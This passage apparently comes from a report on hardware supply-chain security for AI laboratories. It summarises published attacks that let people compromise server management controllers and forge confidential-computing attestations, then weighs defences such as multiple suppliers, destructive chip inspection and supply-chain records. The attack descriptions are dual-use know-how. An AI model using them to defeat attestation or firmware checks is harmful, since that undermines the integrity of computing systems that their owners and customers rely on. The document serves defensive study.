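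A compromised BMC can also defeat the checks on the main computer. NVIDIA's researchers, who found the 18 BMC vulnerabilities described earlier, used one of them to change the host's start-up settings and switch off secure boot. The firmware came from American Megatrends, which supplies many server makers. It lacked several standard protections against attacks on memory. NVIDIA gave the company detailed reports so it could patch the flaws and coordinate fixes with its customers.

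Many newer flaws were still unpatched in the summer of 2026. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) reports 123 confirmed findings in BMCs and similar devices from 31 vendors, 23 of them critical or high-severity. One vendor's update process used only a checksum, which detects accidental damage but not tampering. Another vendor's devices read the key for checking signatures from a file that an attacker could replace. In a sample of about 130,000 devices on companies' internal networks, the new flaws raised the share that an attacker could enter without credentials from 8% to 29%. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner) describes the flaws as largely unpatched in August 2026 and reports that some affected machines contained a million dollars' worth of GPUs.

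Moore also lists a real case of malicious BMC firmware, iLOBleed, which researchers found on HPE management controllers in 2021. It faked firmware upgrades and stayed in place, so an owner who checked the version number through the controller would have seen a false one. Reading the storage chip with separate equipment avoids that problem but takes much longer.

### Forged attestations

The best-studied use of attestation is confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a customer's data in memory so that even the server's owner cannot read it. Customers rely on attestation reports to confirm that the server is running their software under this protection. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found three ways to forge these reports.

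*TEE.fail* describes a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. Intel's and AMD's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, which let the researchers recover secret keys. According to SC Media, these included attestation keys that an attacker could use to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

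Fabricked, an attack on AMD processors, needs no physical access. The server's start-up firmware has to lock the settings that direct memory traffic, but malicious firmware can leave them unlocked. The processor's security unit then reports that protection is on when it is off. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and that AMD's notice lists firmware updates, including some for older generations.

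*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a $159 circuit board that blocks chosen writes to memory. The processor keeps reading the old data, which still decrypts correctly. On Intel processors, the researchers used this to replace the recorded hash of a malicious virtual machine with that of a legitimate one, and the processor signed the false report. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that a simple software patch is not feasible. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist attacks that require physical access.

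That answer is little help to a laboratory worried about its supply chain, because De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering during delivery as one way to install the board. But the attacker would also need to control the server's software, so a laboratory that guards its own machines is less exposed than a customer renting someone else's.

Attestation can mislead even when the report is genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research in which a client checked a legitimate server's report but sent its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

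Attestation doesn't check the chip's circuit, even if nobody can forge or divert the report, because the hashes depend only on the firmware. If someone altered the circuits that multiply numbers, the chip would still compute the correct hashes, sign them with its genuine key and pass. A chip with an altered attestation circuit could report approved firmware whatever it was running. The maker's certificate helps expose counterfeits, but it doesn't prove that the foundry built the chip as designed. Attestation could catch altered firmware on a DPU, the kind of device Eclypsium used to change a running model, but not a trojan in the DPU's circuit.

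### Comparing the remedies

RAND recommends that laboratories vet their suppliers. A laboratory could also buy chips from several companies, destructively inspect a random sample, or keep records of where each component has been. The entries in the table are inferences from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from several suppliers that recheck each other's work | A trojan or malicious firmware in one supplier's products | Tampering in steps that nobody rechecks | A second set of machines and software that runs on both |
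| Random destructive inspection | Visible differences between the circuit and its design | A trojan in the design itself, lookalike cells, or a few altered chips in a large delivery | The chips, a microscopy laboratory and access to the layout |
| Supply-chain records | Swapped parts and devices added during delivery | Tampering by the companies that make the parts | Serial numbers, seals and checks at each handover |

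Buying chips from several suppliers helps if a laboratory uses one make to recompute steps that another has done. Without that check, if a laboratory trained one model on two makes at once, an attacker could alter the model by compromising either. TSMC manufactures leading AI chips for both NVIDIA and AMD, so the two makes might share a foundry. Even so, an attacker there would have to make two different designs produce the same wrong result to pass the check.

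Destructive inspection works best against tampering that affects a whole production line. If every chip contains a trojan that the inspectors can recognise, inspecting one chip is enough. If only 1% do, the inspectors must destroy 299 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding one. At an assumed $30,000 per GPU, that is about $9 million of hardware, which is affordable for a cluster costing billions. But if an attacker replaced one GPU out of 10,000, the inspectors would have to destroy 9,500 for the same chance. Supply-chain records are more useful in that case, since someone would have had to swap the part after it left the factory.

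None of the work described here tests these remedies on the chips that train large models. For a convincing test, a manufacturer would have to build accelerators on a current manufacturing process and put trojans in some of them. The trojans should include lookalike cells, changes in doping and a programmable trojan that can alter a training run. Inspectors would get the layout files and a random sample of chips without knowing how many were altered. They should report false alarms as well as misses, because a chip may have a billion cells, and even one false alarm per million would leave a thousand for people to examine.

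For firmware, independent testers could get administrator access and a few days alone with a server, then try to install altered firmware that still passes attestation. They should try again after every fix, since Supermicro's first two fixes failed. The laboratory could also read the storage chips in randomly chosen servers and compare their contents byte for byte with the manufacturers' releases. If 300 servers all matched, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its servers had altered firmware.
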